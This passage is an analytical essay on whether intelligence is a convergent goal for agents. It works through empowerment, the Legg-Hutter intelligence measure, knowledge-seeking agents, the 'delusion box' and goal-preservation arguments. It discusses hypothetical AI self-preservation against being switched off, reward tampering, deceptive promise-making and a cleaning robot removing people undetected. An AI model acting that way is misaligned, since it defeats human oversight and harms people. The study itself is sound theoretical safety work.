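Intelligence, unlike the other candidates, can make all the others more useful. Someone who thinks better can choose better things to buy with the same money and get more use out of each. She can also discover means that nobody knew about. Glassmakers had used uranium as a colouring for about a century when scientists discovered in 1938 that its atoms could split and release energy, and having more uranium would not have been enough to reveal this.

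Even recognising a general means takes some thought. Lock picks might give their owner more options in a city, but on a remote mountain they are just extra weight. An agent has to predict where it will be before it can tell which tools will keep its options open.

We can quantify this with the formula for empowerment. Suppose an agent can pull one of two unmarked levers once. One lever opens a gate and the other closes it, but someone swaps them at random every night. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it has no control over the gate, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Learning which is which raises its empowerment to 1 bit, even though the levers themselves haven't changed.

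But if someone disconnects both levers, the agent that knows how they used to work also has 0 bits. Knowledge and levers each add one bit if the agent has the other, and nothing if it doesn't. Economists call inputs like these complements, and asking which of the two opens the gate makes little sense.

Control and the capacity to learn may also limit each other. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) describes a proof that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity. Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations can affect what it does. Learning requires plasticity, so an agent that maximised its control could not also maximise its capacity to learn.

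### When means need each other

The argument for convergence requires cognition to crowd out the other means, and complements make this difficult. Suppose an agent's growth depends on its resources K and its cognition C as follows:

growth = A × K^0.7 × C^0.3

A is a constant, and the exponents are only for illustration. The agent can acquire any mix of the two inputs that totals 100 units. With 10 units of cognition, the product K^0.7 × C^0.3 is about 47. With 30 it is 54, with 50 it is 50, and with 90 it is 19. With 100 units of cognition and no resources, it is 0.

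The best division is 30% cognition (C) and 70% resources (K). An extra unit of cognition adds 0.3 × growth/C, and an extra unit of resources adds 0.7 × growth/K. If one of these gains is larger, the agent grows faster by shifting units to that input. The gains are equal when C/K = 3/7, so the agent stops shifting there.

This calculation doesn't include the time horizon. If A is set so that the best division gives growth of 5% a year, putting 90% into cognition gives about 1.8%. After 100 years of continuous compounding, an agent using the best division has grown 148-fold, and one putting 90% into cognition has grown about 6-fold. A longer horizon increases the loss from a wrong division but doesn't change which division is best, as long as the agent can freely convert one input into the other. If cognition had an exponent of 0.9, the best share would be 90% over any horizon.

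So cognition can be useful for every goal without being the best use of the same resources. In the example, an agent with no cognition would gain enormously from its first unit, whatever its goal, but an agent that already held 30% would lose by adding more. Convergence depends on the value of the next unit, and a general argument that intelligence is useful does little to establish that value.

A defender could reasonably object that the example treats thinking as something an agent uses up, whereas a discovery lasts. Suppose an agent could give up half its resources to make a discovery that permanently raised its growth from 5% to 6% a year. It would take about 69 years to catch up, so the trade is worthwhile for an agent with a 100-year horizon but not for one with a 50-year horizon. A long horizon can therefore lead an agent to devote more resources to research. But the agent only has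 to make the discovery once, and the larger its resources, the more the discovery is worth. For the share of its resources devoted to research to stay high, the agent needs an endless supply of discoveries that are worth the resources they require.

### What would push the share towards 100%

In the example, cognition wouldn't take up a larger share of the agent's budget even if it became very cheap. If its price halved, the agent would buy twice as much and still spend 30% of its budget on it.

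The result changes if cognition can easily replace resources. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If cognition becomes 1% cheaper relative to resources, the agent raises its ratio of cognition to resources by about σ%. If cognition becomes d times cheaper relative to resources and σ stays constant, the ratio of spending on cognition to spending on resources is multiplied by d^(σ−1). In the example σ is 1, so the spending ratio doesn't change.

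Suppose instead that σ is 2, the agent starts by spending 30% on cognition, and cognition becomes 100 times cheaper. The share rises to about 98%. If σ is 0.5, the same fall in price cuts the share to about 4%, because the agent can buy all the thinking it can use for very little and spends the rest on what is still scarce. Learning to think 100 times more efficiently has the same effect as this fall in price, so it could also raise or lower the share spent on cognition.

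Thought can replace matter and energy in some cases. A better design lets engineers build a bridge with less steel, and better planning saves a delivery company fuel. But lifting a kilogram by a metre on Earth takes at least 9.8 joules, however well the crane is designed. If a machine wastes 90% of its energy, a perfect redesign can multiply its output by ten, after which only more energy will help. Thinking also uses matter and energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of a whole system, including its body and energy use, and considers how much control the system gets per joule. An agent that turned all its matter into computers would still need something to power them.

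Easy substitution isn't enough for cognition's share of resources to approach 100% either, if the returns to cognition fall. Suppose output is K + 10√C, where C is cognition and K is all other resources, so the agent can produce output with either input alone. Another unit of cognition adds 5/√C, which drops to 1, the value of another unit of K, when C reaches 25. An agent with 100 units in total should therefore put 25 into cognition, and so should an agent with 10,000, for which 25 units is a quarter of 1%. For the share to approach 100%, cognition must be able to replace nearly everything else, and each further unit of it must remain worth at least as much as a unit of what it replaces.

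### Returns to intelligence

How quickly the returns fall depends on what the extra thinking consists of. The simplest way to calculate empowerment on the grid is to check every sequence of actions, and this gives steeply falling returns to computing power. With five actions available, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9.8 million of ten. Looking ten steps ahead instead of five takes 3,125 times as much work, but the number of cells within reach rises only from 61 to 221.

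However, most of those sequences end in the same few cells, so a program that tracks cells instead of sequences avoids nearly all the work. Salge and colleagues describe a related shortcut, which keeps only the sequences that add most to empowerment and builds longer plans from them. A better method can help far more than a faster computer, but an agent can adopt each shortcut only once, and there may not always be another as good.

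Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This suggests ideas in an established field become harder to find. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because adding people to a field isn't the same as making one mind much cleverer. A much cleverer mind might find a way round the problem that no number of ordinary researchers would.

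There is some evidence from nature that more information processing isn't always worth the energy it takes. Salge and colleagues note that fish living in permanent darkness have little use for good eyes, and expect adaptation to shrink both the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them. They regard any processing beyond what an organism needs as a burden that evolution should remove. But this evidence is about animals with little energy to spare, and an agent with a star's worth of energy could waste more of it.

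The strongest version of the argument depends on the returns never falling. This evidence makes that hard to assume, though it doesn't establish a general rate of return.

### Goals that more intelligence doesn't serve

Some goals need very little intelligence, and any more is wasted on them. A player who knows the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses can't improve on it by becoming more intelligent. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees might save some fuel if it could predict the weather, but it would gain nothing from understanding cosmology.

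For others it does harm. A reader who wants to be surprised by the end of a detective story is worse off if she works out who the murderer is on page ten. A doctor running a blind trial, in which neither doctors nor patients should know who is getting the drug, may spoil the trial by guessing correctly. An agent with the final goal of minimising the amount of computation in the universe would count every thought as bad in itself, although it might accept a great deal of thinking now to prevent more later.

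Intelligence can also make an agent less welcome to others. Someone choosing a partner for a deal may prefer one who can't find the loopholes. If both sides know this, the more capable candidate loses the deal to the less capable one, even if she would never have used the loopholes.

A defender of convergence can fairly say that most of these cases are unusual, or that they require ignorance of one particular thing rather than general stupidity. The detective-story reader needs intelligence for everything else in her life, and the doctor needs it to design the trial. This answers the claim that intelligence is often harmful. But it doesn't address the more ordinary cases, in which an agent has enough intelligence for its purposes and other uses for its resources, because those cases don't depend on unusual goals.

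## Should a value system based on reward and one based on intelligence converge?

An agent that values intelligence only as a means will stop investing in it when the resources would serve its goals better elsewhere, while one that values intelligence for its own sake would continue. Researchers have described both kinds of agent mathematically, so it is possible to compare their behavior over a long time horizon.

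A reward-seeker maximises the total of a reward signal controlled by something outside it, like the score in a video game. A value system based on intelligence is harder to define, because "valuing intelligence" could mean wanting to know more, to predict accurately, or to be more capable. Most of the mathematical work concerns knowledge-seekers, which value learning about their world whether or not the knowledge is useful for anything else.

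### Intelligence as average reward

The two designs are less independent than they look, because the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence relies on reward. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure this, they needed a way to give any agent a goal. Explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and many machines, so they used a reward signal, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. Their measure is:

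Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

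For example, suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.03, while a generalist that earns 0.5 in both scores about 0.08. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

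Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no time horizon of its own. They considered using a discount factor, but any fixed value would limit how far ahead the agent looked, and there would always be a task that required looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Instead, they capped the total reward and let each environment determine when the rewards arrive.

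AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. It considers every environment a program can describe, infers from experience which ones it is likely to be in, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Researchers still use the measure as an ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to describe the range from human-level AI to superintelligence.

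The weights are more controversial than the rewards. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the assumption that simpler environments should count for more. However, some environments have to count for more than others. Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, and only left gives a reward of 1 in one environment, while only right does in another. If the two environments count equally, every agent averages 1/2. The same is true over many rounds if every pattern of rewards is equally likely, because past rewards then don't help predict future ones.

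Intelligence in this sense is average success at earning reward, so defining it requires first defining the rewards and how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract way, but point out that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

This makes Υ a strange thing to value for its own sake. An agent that wanted only to raise its own Υ would want to be good at getting rewards, mostly in environments it will never encounter. The ideal agent by that standard is AIXI, which values reward and not Υ. A knowledge-seeker would score badly. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A knowledge-seeker could study it for a lifetime and score no higher there than an agent that did nothing. In most other environments, it would lose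 reward whenever the most informative action wasn't the most rewarding one.

### Intelligence before goals

*Human motivation* uses a different idea of intelligence, because the curiosity it describes can operate before there is any reward to earn. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) defend a related view in *Open Ended Intelligence*, objecting that Legg and Hutter's definition starts too late, because an intelligent creature must first form goals and find problems worth solving. Giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others does not avoid the difficulty, since anything it did for some of those goals would harm the rest.

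Babies aren't born with a list of problems to solve, but a mind that looks for patterns still has to choose which ones to look for. It could memorise the position of every leaf on a tree or work out how trees grow. If it prefers patterns that summarise many observations briefly, or that it can learn quickly, that preference has the same function as a reward.

*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, describes a general *utility agent* that gives a number to each possible history and plans to maximize that number. The agent is a reward-seeker if the number is the reward in the latest observation, and a knowledge-seeker if it is the amount the agent has learned. The two can have the same planner and the same model of the world, and differ only in their final values. According to the orthogonality thesis, making both of them more intelligent would not remove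 this difference.

### Is reward enough?

A reward-seeker may still have to become intelligent. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment would produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Their example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It needs perception to recognise dirty utensils, memory to find them, language to predict messes from what people say, and social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Their claim goes further than the reward hypothesis, a common assumption in the field that any goal can be expressed as maximising total reward.

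Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. He thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn not to kill by trial and error, so its designers would have to supply that rule. They would also have to decide how it should trade off its objectives when time is short.

This is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot would be unintelligent. The robot might need more intelligence to get rid of everyone who makes a mess, without being stopped, than to wash up. Glukhov's example counts against convergence because it describes an agent that becomes more capable without coming to value anything except cleanliness.

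His examples from economics raise a different problem. He says a typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing from innovating, or even to lose slightly, because the rest of society gets most of the benefit. Yet people keep innovating. If we add a new reward, such as a sense of calling or fulfilment, whenever someone's behaviour doesn't fit, the theory can accommodate any behaviour and so predicts nothing. This objection is stronger for people, whose rewards we have to guess, than for machines, whose designers can choose the reward and inspect it directly.

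Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, it produces only as much as the environment requires. If an agent can get the maximum reward without exploring, its training gives it no incentive to learn to explore.

### Agents that want to know

Someone has to decide what earns AIXI a reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, by Laurent Orseau, proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. An ordinary reward-seeker must choose between exploiting what it already knows and exploring in case there is something better. Orseau said his agent doesn't face this dilemma, because for a knowledge-seeker "exploration is exploitation" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk).

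One version of the agent values surprise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives its utility as:

u(x) = −log ξ(x)

Here x is everything the agent has observed, and ξ(x) is the probability it would have given to those observations in advance. With a base-2 logarithm, an observation the agent gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of 1/1,000 adds about 10. In a deterministic world, a surprise always shows that some of the agent's theories were wrong, so seeking surprise is a reasonable way to seek knowledge.

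When outcomes are partly random, surprise is a poor measure of how much an agent learns. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first toss gives an average of 0.81 bits of surprise, but only 0.31 bits of information about which kind of coin it is. If the coin turns out to be fair, each further toss gives another bit of surprise, so an agent that seeks surprise could keep tossing it forever without learning anything else. Orseau told MIRI that his first agent works only in deterministic environments.

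An agent that seeks surprise faces what researchers call the noisy-television problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined such an agent in front of a screen of random white noise. It would never leave, because each picture is unpredictable. Schmidhuber's solution, which the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) describes in *Natural curiosity*, was to reward progress in finding patterns. The noise then becomes boring because it contains no pattern to find. A dark room is boring too, because the agent learns its only pattern at once.

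In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter solved the problem by measuring how much the agent's observations change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, another toss is worth nothing because it doesn't change those beliefs. They proved that this agent doesn't count noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps it can't escape, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

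These designs differ from one another as much as they differ from a reward-seeker. An agent that valued accurate predictions would choose the dark room, where its predictions are never wrong. An agent that valued surprise would choose the noisy screen, and one that valued progress would leave both. Anyone who claims that minds will converge on valuing intelligence has to specify which of these values they mean.

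*AIXIjs* suggests that knowledge-seekers avoid arbitrary rewards, because knowledge is an objective quantity once we fix the theories the agent considers and the initial probabilities it assigns them. But these choices affect what the agent finds worth doing. For example, an agent that suspects a coin has two heads will toss it to find out, while one that is certain the coin is fair never will.

### Two levers

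A simple example shows when a reward-seeker and a knowledge-seeker act alike. Each round, the agent can pull one of two levers. The familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The unfamiliar lever has a 0.3 probability of always giving a reward of 1 and a 0.7 probability of never giving any, and a single pull reveals which kind it is.

Always pulling the familiar lever is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the agent tries the unfamiliar lever, it has a 0.3 chance of earning 1 every round, and a 0.7 chance of earning nothing this round and going back to the familiar lever for 0.6 a round. That plan is worth (0.3 + 0.42γ)/(1 − γ), which is higher when γ is above about 0.71. With γ at 0.9, trying the unfamiliar lever raises the expected total from 6 to 6.78. With γ at 0.5, it lowers it from 1.2 to 1.02. Without discounting, trying the unfamiliar lever is worthwhile if there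 are at least four rounds left.

A knowledge-seeker tries the unfamiliar lever whatever its γ, because the first pull provides 0.88 bits of information and the familiar lever provides none. So a patient reward-seeker and a knowledge-seeker make the same first move. Afterwards, the reward-seeker chooses whichever lever gives more reward and averages 0.72 a round. The knowledge-seeker has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer either lever. If it chooses at random, its average reward is 0.45 a round.

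A long horizon gives a reward-seeker more reason to explore. Even if the unfamiliar lever had only a 0.01 chance of giving a reward of 1, an agent with γ above 0.993 would try it. However small the chance, some γ below 1 is high enough to make the agent try the lever, as long as it can go back to the familiar one. A very patient reward-seeker in a new world might therefore look just like a knowledge-seeker.

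The resemblance depends on whether resolving the uncertainty could bring more reward. If the unfamiliar lever could never yield a reward above 0.5, a reward-seeker would leave it alone forever, but a knowledge-seeker would still pull it. If pulling the lever had a 0.7 chance of permanently breaking both machines, trying it would be worth half as much to the reward-seeker as leaving it alone, however patient the reward-seeker was. A knowledge-seeker might leave it alone too, if it needed the machines for other experiments.

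A reward-seeker can therefore end up permanently ignorant. With γ at 0.7, it never tries the unfamiliar lever, although that lever has a 30% chance of giving more reward forever. Even AIXI has this weakness. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, AIXI doesn't always approach optimal behaviour in the long run, and it can do badly if its starting assumptions are bad. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough, unlike an agent with a built-in bonus for novelty.

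Even in a world with endless things to discover, useful uncertainty would eventually run out if there is a limit to how much reward an agent can get. Suppose an agent already earns 0.99 of a possible 1 each round, and could give up one round's reward to make a discovery that brings it to 1 forever. With γ at 0.99, the discovery exactly makes up for the lost reward, and any smaller improvement isn't worth a round. With γ at 0.999, the agent would gain about ten times what it gave up. A longer horizon therefore postpones the end of research, but research still ends for any fixed γ below 1. If reward has no limit, as when it is the number of paperclips, useful uncertainty might never run out.

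The knowledge-seeker can also come to resemble the reward-seeker. It is indifferent between the levers only if it has no use for the money. If it needed money to build a telescope, it would choose the lever that paid more and save. Both agents would then want income, security and better tools, as instrumental convergence suggests, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart until the telescope was finished.

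### Agents that can change their own inputs

The example assumes that an agent can get reward only by pulling levers. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau asked what agents would do if they had a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. They argued that a reward-seeker would use the box to give itself the maximum reward. An agent that wanted to predict accurately would use it too, to make its observations as predictable as it liked. A knowledge-seeker would have no reason to use it, because observations it wrote itself contain no information about the world.

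The agents from the first round diverge when they have a delusion box as well as the two levers. The reward-seeker, whatever its γ, uses the box to set its reward to 1 and leaves it there, so it never learns what the unfamiliar lever does. The knowledge-seeker still pulls the unfamiliar lever, and might switch on the box once to see how it works.

Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter an agent's program, so the agent can die. A reward-seeker with a delusion box then acts much like an agent whose only goal is survival, because only death can interrupt its reward. Agents that pursue a fixed goal or accurate predictions also act more like the survival agent, although they give up some information from the world to do so. The knowledge-seeker becomes more timid but keeps exploring.

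If this is right, the most patient reward-seekers end up valuing intelligence mainly as a defence. Such an agent might learn a great deal about asteroids, power stations and the people who could switch it off, but it would have no reason to learn about anything that couldn't affect its survival.

Much of Ring and Orseau's argument is informal, and it applies only to agents that want the reward signal itself. An agent that learns from reward may come to want something else, like the agent that learned to collect keys. A program trained to win at chess might have no interest in a device that reported a win without a game. We can therefore learn more from the delusion box about what it would mean to value reward than about what training with reward produces.

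### Can a mind benefit from curiosity without being curious?

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that people confuse three things: behaving as curious people do, having a drive like human curiosity, and valuing curiosity for its own sake. A capable AI would probably need to notice when something surprised it and investigate until it understood. But it could do this because understanding is useful. Similarly, it could stay out of the road without fearing death, because it could work out that it won't be able to fetch the coffee if a truck hits it.

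The patient reward-seeker with two levers is such an agent. It investigates the unfamiliar lever without valuing the knowledge it gets. However, it can do the calculation only because it knows what rewards the lever might give and how likely each one is. An animal or a newly built machine often doesn't know how its discoveries will be useful.

Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, argues that animals need curiosity as a drive because they see only part of their surroundings and may go a long time without any reward. AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess, had no curiosity and learned entirely from winning and losing. This worked because it could see the whole board and games are short, averaging about 40 moves a side.

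The video game Montezuma's Revenge is more like an animal's situation. To reach the first key in its labyrinth of 99 rooms, the player must follow a precise route over ladders and ropes and jump over a skull. According to one estimate, random play reaches that key once in every 500,000 attempts. Until then, the temporal-difference rule leaves all the values of an agent that learns only from reward where they started. Agents that get an extra reward for surprise do well at the game.

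Many animals seem to want information for its own sake. Rats that were deprived of food for 24 hours and then returned to cages with fresh bedding explored the bedding before they ate. Other rats crossed an electrified floor to reach a new area when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. In an experiment with octopuses, hungry octopuses touched clams more than full octopuses did, but both groups touched plastic toys equally often, so they probably didn't mistake the toys for food. This resembles the devaluation tests with rats, except that the octopuses' interest in the toys didn't depend on hunger to begin with.

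This play can be useful later. Researchers raised some rats in bare cages and others in cages with toys and tunnels, then chased each rat around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car. Only the rats that had grown up with things to explore found the hidden way out within three minutes.

The evidence supports the claim in *Human motivation* that curiosity is a drive of its own, but it doesn't suggest that curiosity comes to dominate other drives. The hungry rats explored their bedding only for a while. People also tend to be most curious when they are moderately sure of an answer, and less curious when they are very sure or have no idea. So the more someone learns about a particular question, the less curious about it they should eventually become. One could reply that every answer raises new questions, and for some people it clearly does.

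Readers of Soares's argument disagreed about whether advanced machines would need curiosity. One thought powerful minds would probably have it by default, because it is so effective at improving a machine that isn't yet clever enough to plan its own research. Another replied that animals need curiosity because they live short lives and can't directly copy what others have learned. Robots that pooled their experience, this reader argued, could explore at random, or each could commit to a different theory and share the results. The second argument seems more convincing for machines that are already widely used than for a single machine in a new environment or the first machines of their kind.

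In the two-lever example, a small amount of curiosity makes a short-sighted agent act like a far-sighted one. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 also gets a bonus for each bit it learns. It would lose 0.18 by trying the unfamiliar lever but learn 0.88 bits, so a bonus of a little over 0.2 per bit is enough to make it try. Once it knows what the lever does, the bonus stops and it chooses whichever lever gives more reward.

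This is a problem for the idea that a longer horizon leads minds to value curiosity for its own sake. An agent with γ above 0.71 tries the lever without a bonus, so in this example foresight makes the curiosity drive unnecessary. A long horizon may not help when an agent can't foresee rewards, as in Montezuma's Revenge. But a mind that has made many discoveries can learn that exploring tends to be useful, even when it can't tell what a particular discovery will be good for. The drive seems most valuable to minds that are inexperienced or can't look far ahead, while the convergence argument is about experienced minds with long horizons.

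### Ought they to converge?

If "should" is a prediction, the two value systems can produce much the same behaviour for a long time, but their final values would converge only if an agent replaced its own goal. Neither the reward-seeker nor the knowledge-seeker does this in the models here. If a designer made the reward equal to the amount the agent learned, the two value systems would be the same from the start.

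If "should" means "ought", the answer depends on whether we judge by reward or by knowledge. If we judge by reward, information is worth only the reward it can be expected to add. Before pulling either lever, an agent with γ at 0.9 ought to give up as much as 0.42 in reward to be told what the unfamiliar lever does, but nothing if the answer couldn't change its choice. If we judge by knowledge, an agent that follows this rule is throwing away information, and reward matters only if it enables more research.

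Orseau suggests that knowledge-seeking brings together two kinds of rationality, one aimed at true beliefs and the other at achieving goals. The two do coincide for a knowledge-seeker, because its goal is to learn the truth. But this gives an agent with a different goal no reason to give that goal up.

People who build knowledge-seeking agents need a standard of their own. A knowledge-seeker has one advantage over a reward-seeker, which is that it has no motive to fake its observations. But because it needs no teacher, nobody can steer it with rewards. If poisoning a town's water supply were the most informative experiment available, nothing in its goal would count against it. Some people hope that a curious superintelligence would look after humanity because we are interesting. Soares doubts this, because keeping people around is unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy its curiosity.

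An agent can value knowledge for its own sake and still value other things. The agent with a bonus for learning treats knowledge as an end, but it chooses the lever with the higher reward once it has nothing left to learn. Most people who love knowledge are probably more like this agent than like Orseau's. Anyone arguing that minds ought to value intelligence above everything else would have to show why the bonus should outweigh every other reward. Justifying that by the usefulness of knowledge would repeat the double counting that Yudkowsky found in Roko's proposal.

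## Would an agent that reflects on its goals adopt intelligence as its final goal?

The reward-seeker and the knowledge-seeker never reconsider their final values, but a mind that can rewrite its own goals might. *Human motivation* predicts that reflection would lead such a mind to value cognition above everything else. Whether it would depends on the standard it uses to judge its motives.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

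Yudkowsky's best-known example is about a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. After taking it, Gandhi would kill without regret. But he has to decide before taking it, when he doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses.

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would usually protect their goals for the same reason. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument has four steps:

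1. An agent with goal U considers replacing it with goal G.
2. It predicts what its future self would do with each goal.
3. It still has goal U, so it judges both predictions by U.
4. A future self with goal U will try to do whatever is best by U. A future self with goal G will do this only where the two goals happen to recommend the same actions. Keeping U is therefore at least as good.

For example, suppose an AI has ten days to make paperclips. It can make 2 a day, and each day it spends studying its machinery raises that rate by 1. If it studies for the first s days, it makes (2 + s)(10 − s) paperclips. The best plan is to study for 4 days and then make 6 a day for the other 6, which gives 36. If the AI changed its goal to valuing only knowledge, it would study for all ten days and make none, so it keeps its goal. Even a partial change would reduce the number of paperclips. If it came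 to value a day of study as much as 4 paperclips, it would study for 6 days and make only 32.

With 100 days, the AI should study for 49 of them and make 2,601 paperclips in the rest. A longer horizon gives it reason to study much more, but not to value study for its own sake.

The argument allows ties between keeping a goal and replacing it. In the investment example, the agent that puts off making paperclips forever would lose nothing by switching to a goal of pure accumulation. But it would gain nothing either, and even a small chance that it would one day start making paperclips is a reason to keep the old goal.

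Bostrom points out that the argument applies only to final goals. Agents routinely change their other goals when they learn something, so reflection could raise or lower the value an agent places on intelligence as a means. He expects an agent to value intelligence very highly as a means if its goals are fairly unlimited and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence. But he says we can't assume a superintelligence would share values such as scientific curiosity.

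### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that an agent has an explicit goal to consult, but people often don't have one. Bostrom suggests that we let our values drift partly because we don't know precisely what they are.

This uncertainty is probably the best argument for the premise about reflection. Suppose a woman has 100 hours to give to one of two causes and has no idea which she cares about more. If she chooses now, she can expect to spend 50 hours on the right one. If 20 hours of thought would settle the question, she can expect to spend 80. A mind that is unsure of its goals therefore has a good reason to think before doing anything else. If it is trying to work out what is ultimately worth wanting, it might think indefinitely. But it would be thinking in order to find an answer, so a convincing answer would give it a reason to stop.

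The argument also assumes that the goal stays the same unless the agent decides to change it, but conditioning can change a goal without such a decision. Allport's miser presumably never decided to love money. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) describes systems that revise the criterion by which they judge changes to themselves. The revision is reflexive if the system's own representation of the criterion helps to cause it, and blind otherwise. The goal-preservation argument covers only reflexive revisions, so it leaves open how often blind ones happen, and an agent might be unable to prevent them even if it wanted to.

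According to the same paper, any judgement of a change depends on whether the criterion used is the one held before, during or after it. Gandhi would disapprove of the pill before taking it and approve of it afterwards. A scientist who has gradually come to love curiosity above everything may conclude on reflection that she is right to, and a miser may conclude the same about his love of money. Their approval is weak evidence that reflection caused either value.

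People sometimes choose to change their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This looks like taking the pill, but the person may already want to become someone who loves another in this way. Likewise, a mind that reflects on its goals might make itself prize intelligence because it already wanted to be that kind of mind.

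Finally, the argument assumes that goals are separable from beliefs, so that learning changes what an agent does without changing what it wants. Yudkowsky's idealised planner is built this way, but real minds may not be.

### When changing a goal serves it

Even an ideal planner sometimes has reason to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that probably cover most cases. The agent must expect that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to at least partly observe its goal.

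Sometimes an agent benefits from changing its goal in a way it couldn't by keeping the old goal and acting as the new one would recommend. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything an agent values unless it changes its goal. Because he can check the goal itself, the agent can't satisfy him just by acting differently.

Promises are a more ordinary case. Suppose an AI would benefit if Alice treated it well, so it promises to reward her if she does. Once she had, it would have no reason to keep the promise. Alice knows this, so she treats it badly. If the AI visibly changed its goal so that it hated breaking promises, Alice could trust it, and both would be better off.

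In a negotiation, an agent might instead make itself harder to satisfy. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents have this preference, they will both get nothing. An AI could also exploit its enemies' hostility. A paperclip maximiser could publicly make itself detest green paperclips so that its enemies would produce them out of spite, which would serve its original goal.

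Becoming honest isn't always useful. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AI known to be incapable of lying will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so if it says nothing, attackers can infer that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI values being left alone at 10, a raid at 7 and destruction at 0. If it can't lie, it averages 5. If everyone knows it can lie, attackers ignore its announcements and raid the fields, so it gets 7. If a raid were worth only 3, the AI would do better to be unable to lie.

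A series of such changes can take an agent far from its original goal, even if it approves of each one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser can each expect to make 100 of their own product if they fight. If they both adopt the goal of maximising the average of the two quantities, they can make 150 of each, so both agree. Then a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 100 of each product, while joining the AI would mean 250 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war is worth 100 and joining is worth 125, so they join, and the former paperclip maximiser now regards paperclips as bad.

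Miller and colleagues describe this danger and suggest that when the agent first changes its goal, it could make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would count as a loss under its original goal. They note, however, that if the agent makes its new goal too easy to undo, its allies will trust it less.

The agents in these cases come to value keeping their word, getting a large share, or their allies' products, rather than intelligence in particular. An agent would adopt intelligence as part of its final goal if it formed an alliance with an agent that already valued intelligence, but it would also adopt thumbtacks if its ally valued those. In the paper's opening story, allies grow warier of an AI as it gets smarter, because it may find better ways to betray them.

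Intelligence affects which changes an agent makes to its goals, because a more intelligent agent probably understands bargaining better. Miller and colleagues therefore reject "strong orthogonality", the claim that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that every such combination is possible in some environment. For instance, an agent far more powerful than everyone else needn't care how others treat it, so it has little reason to change its goals.

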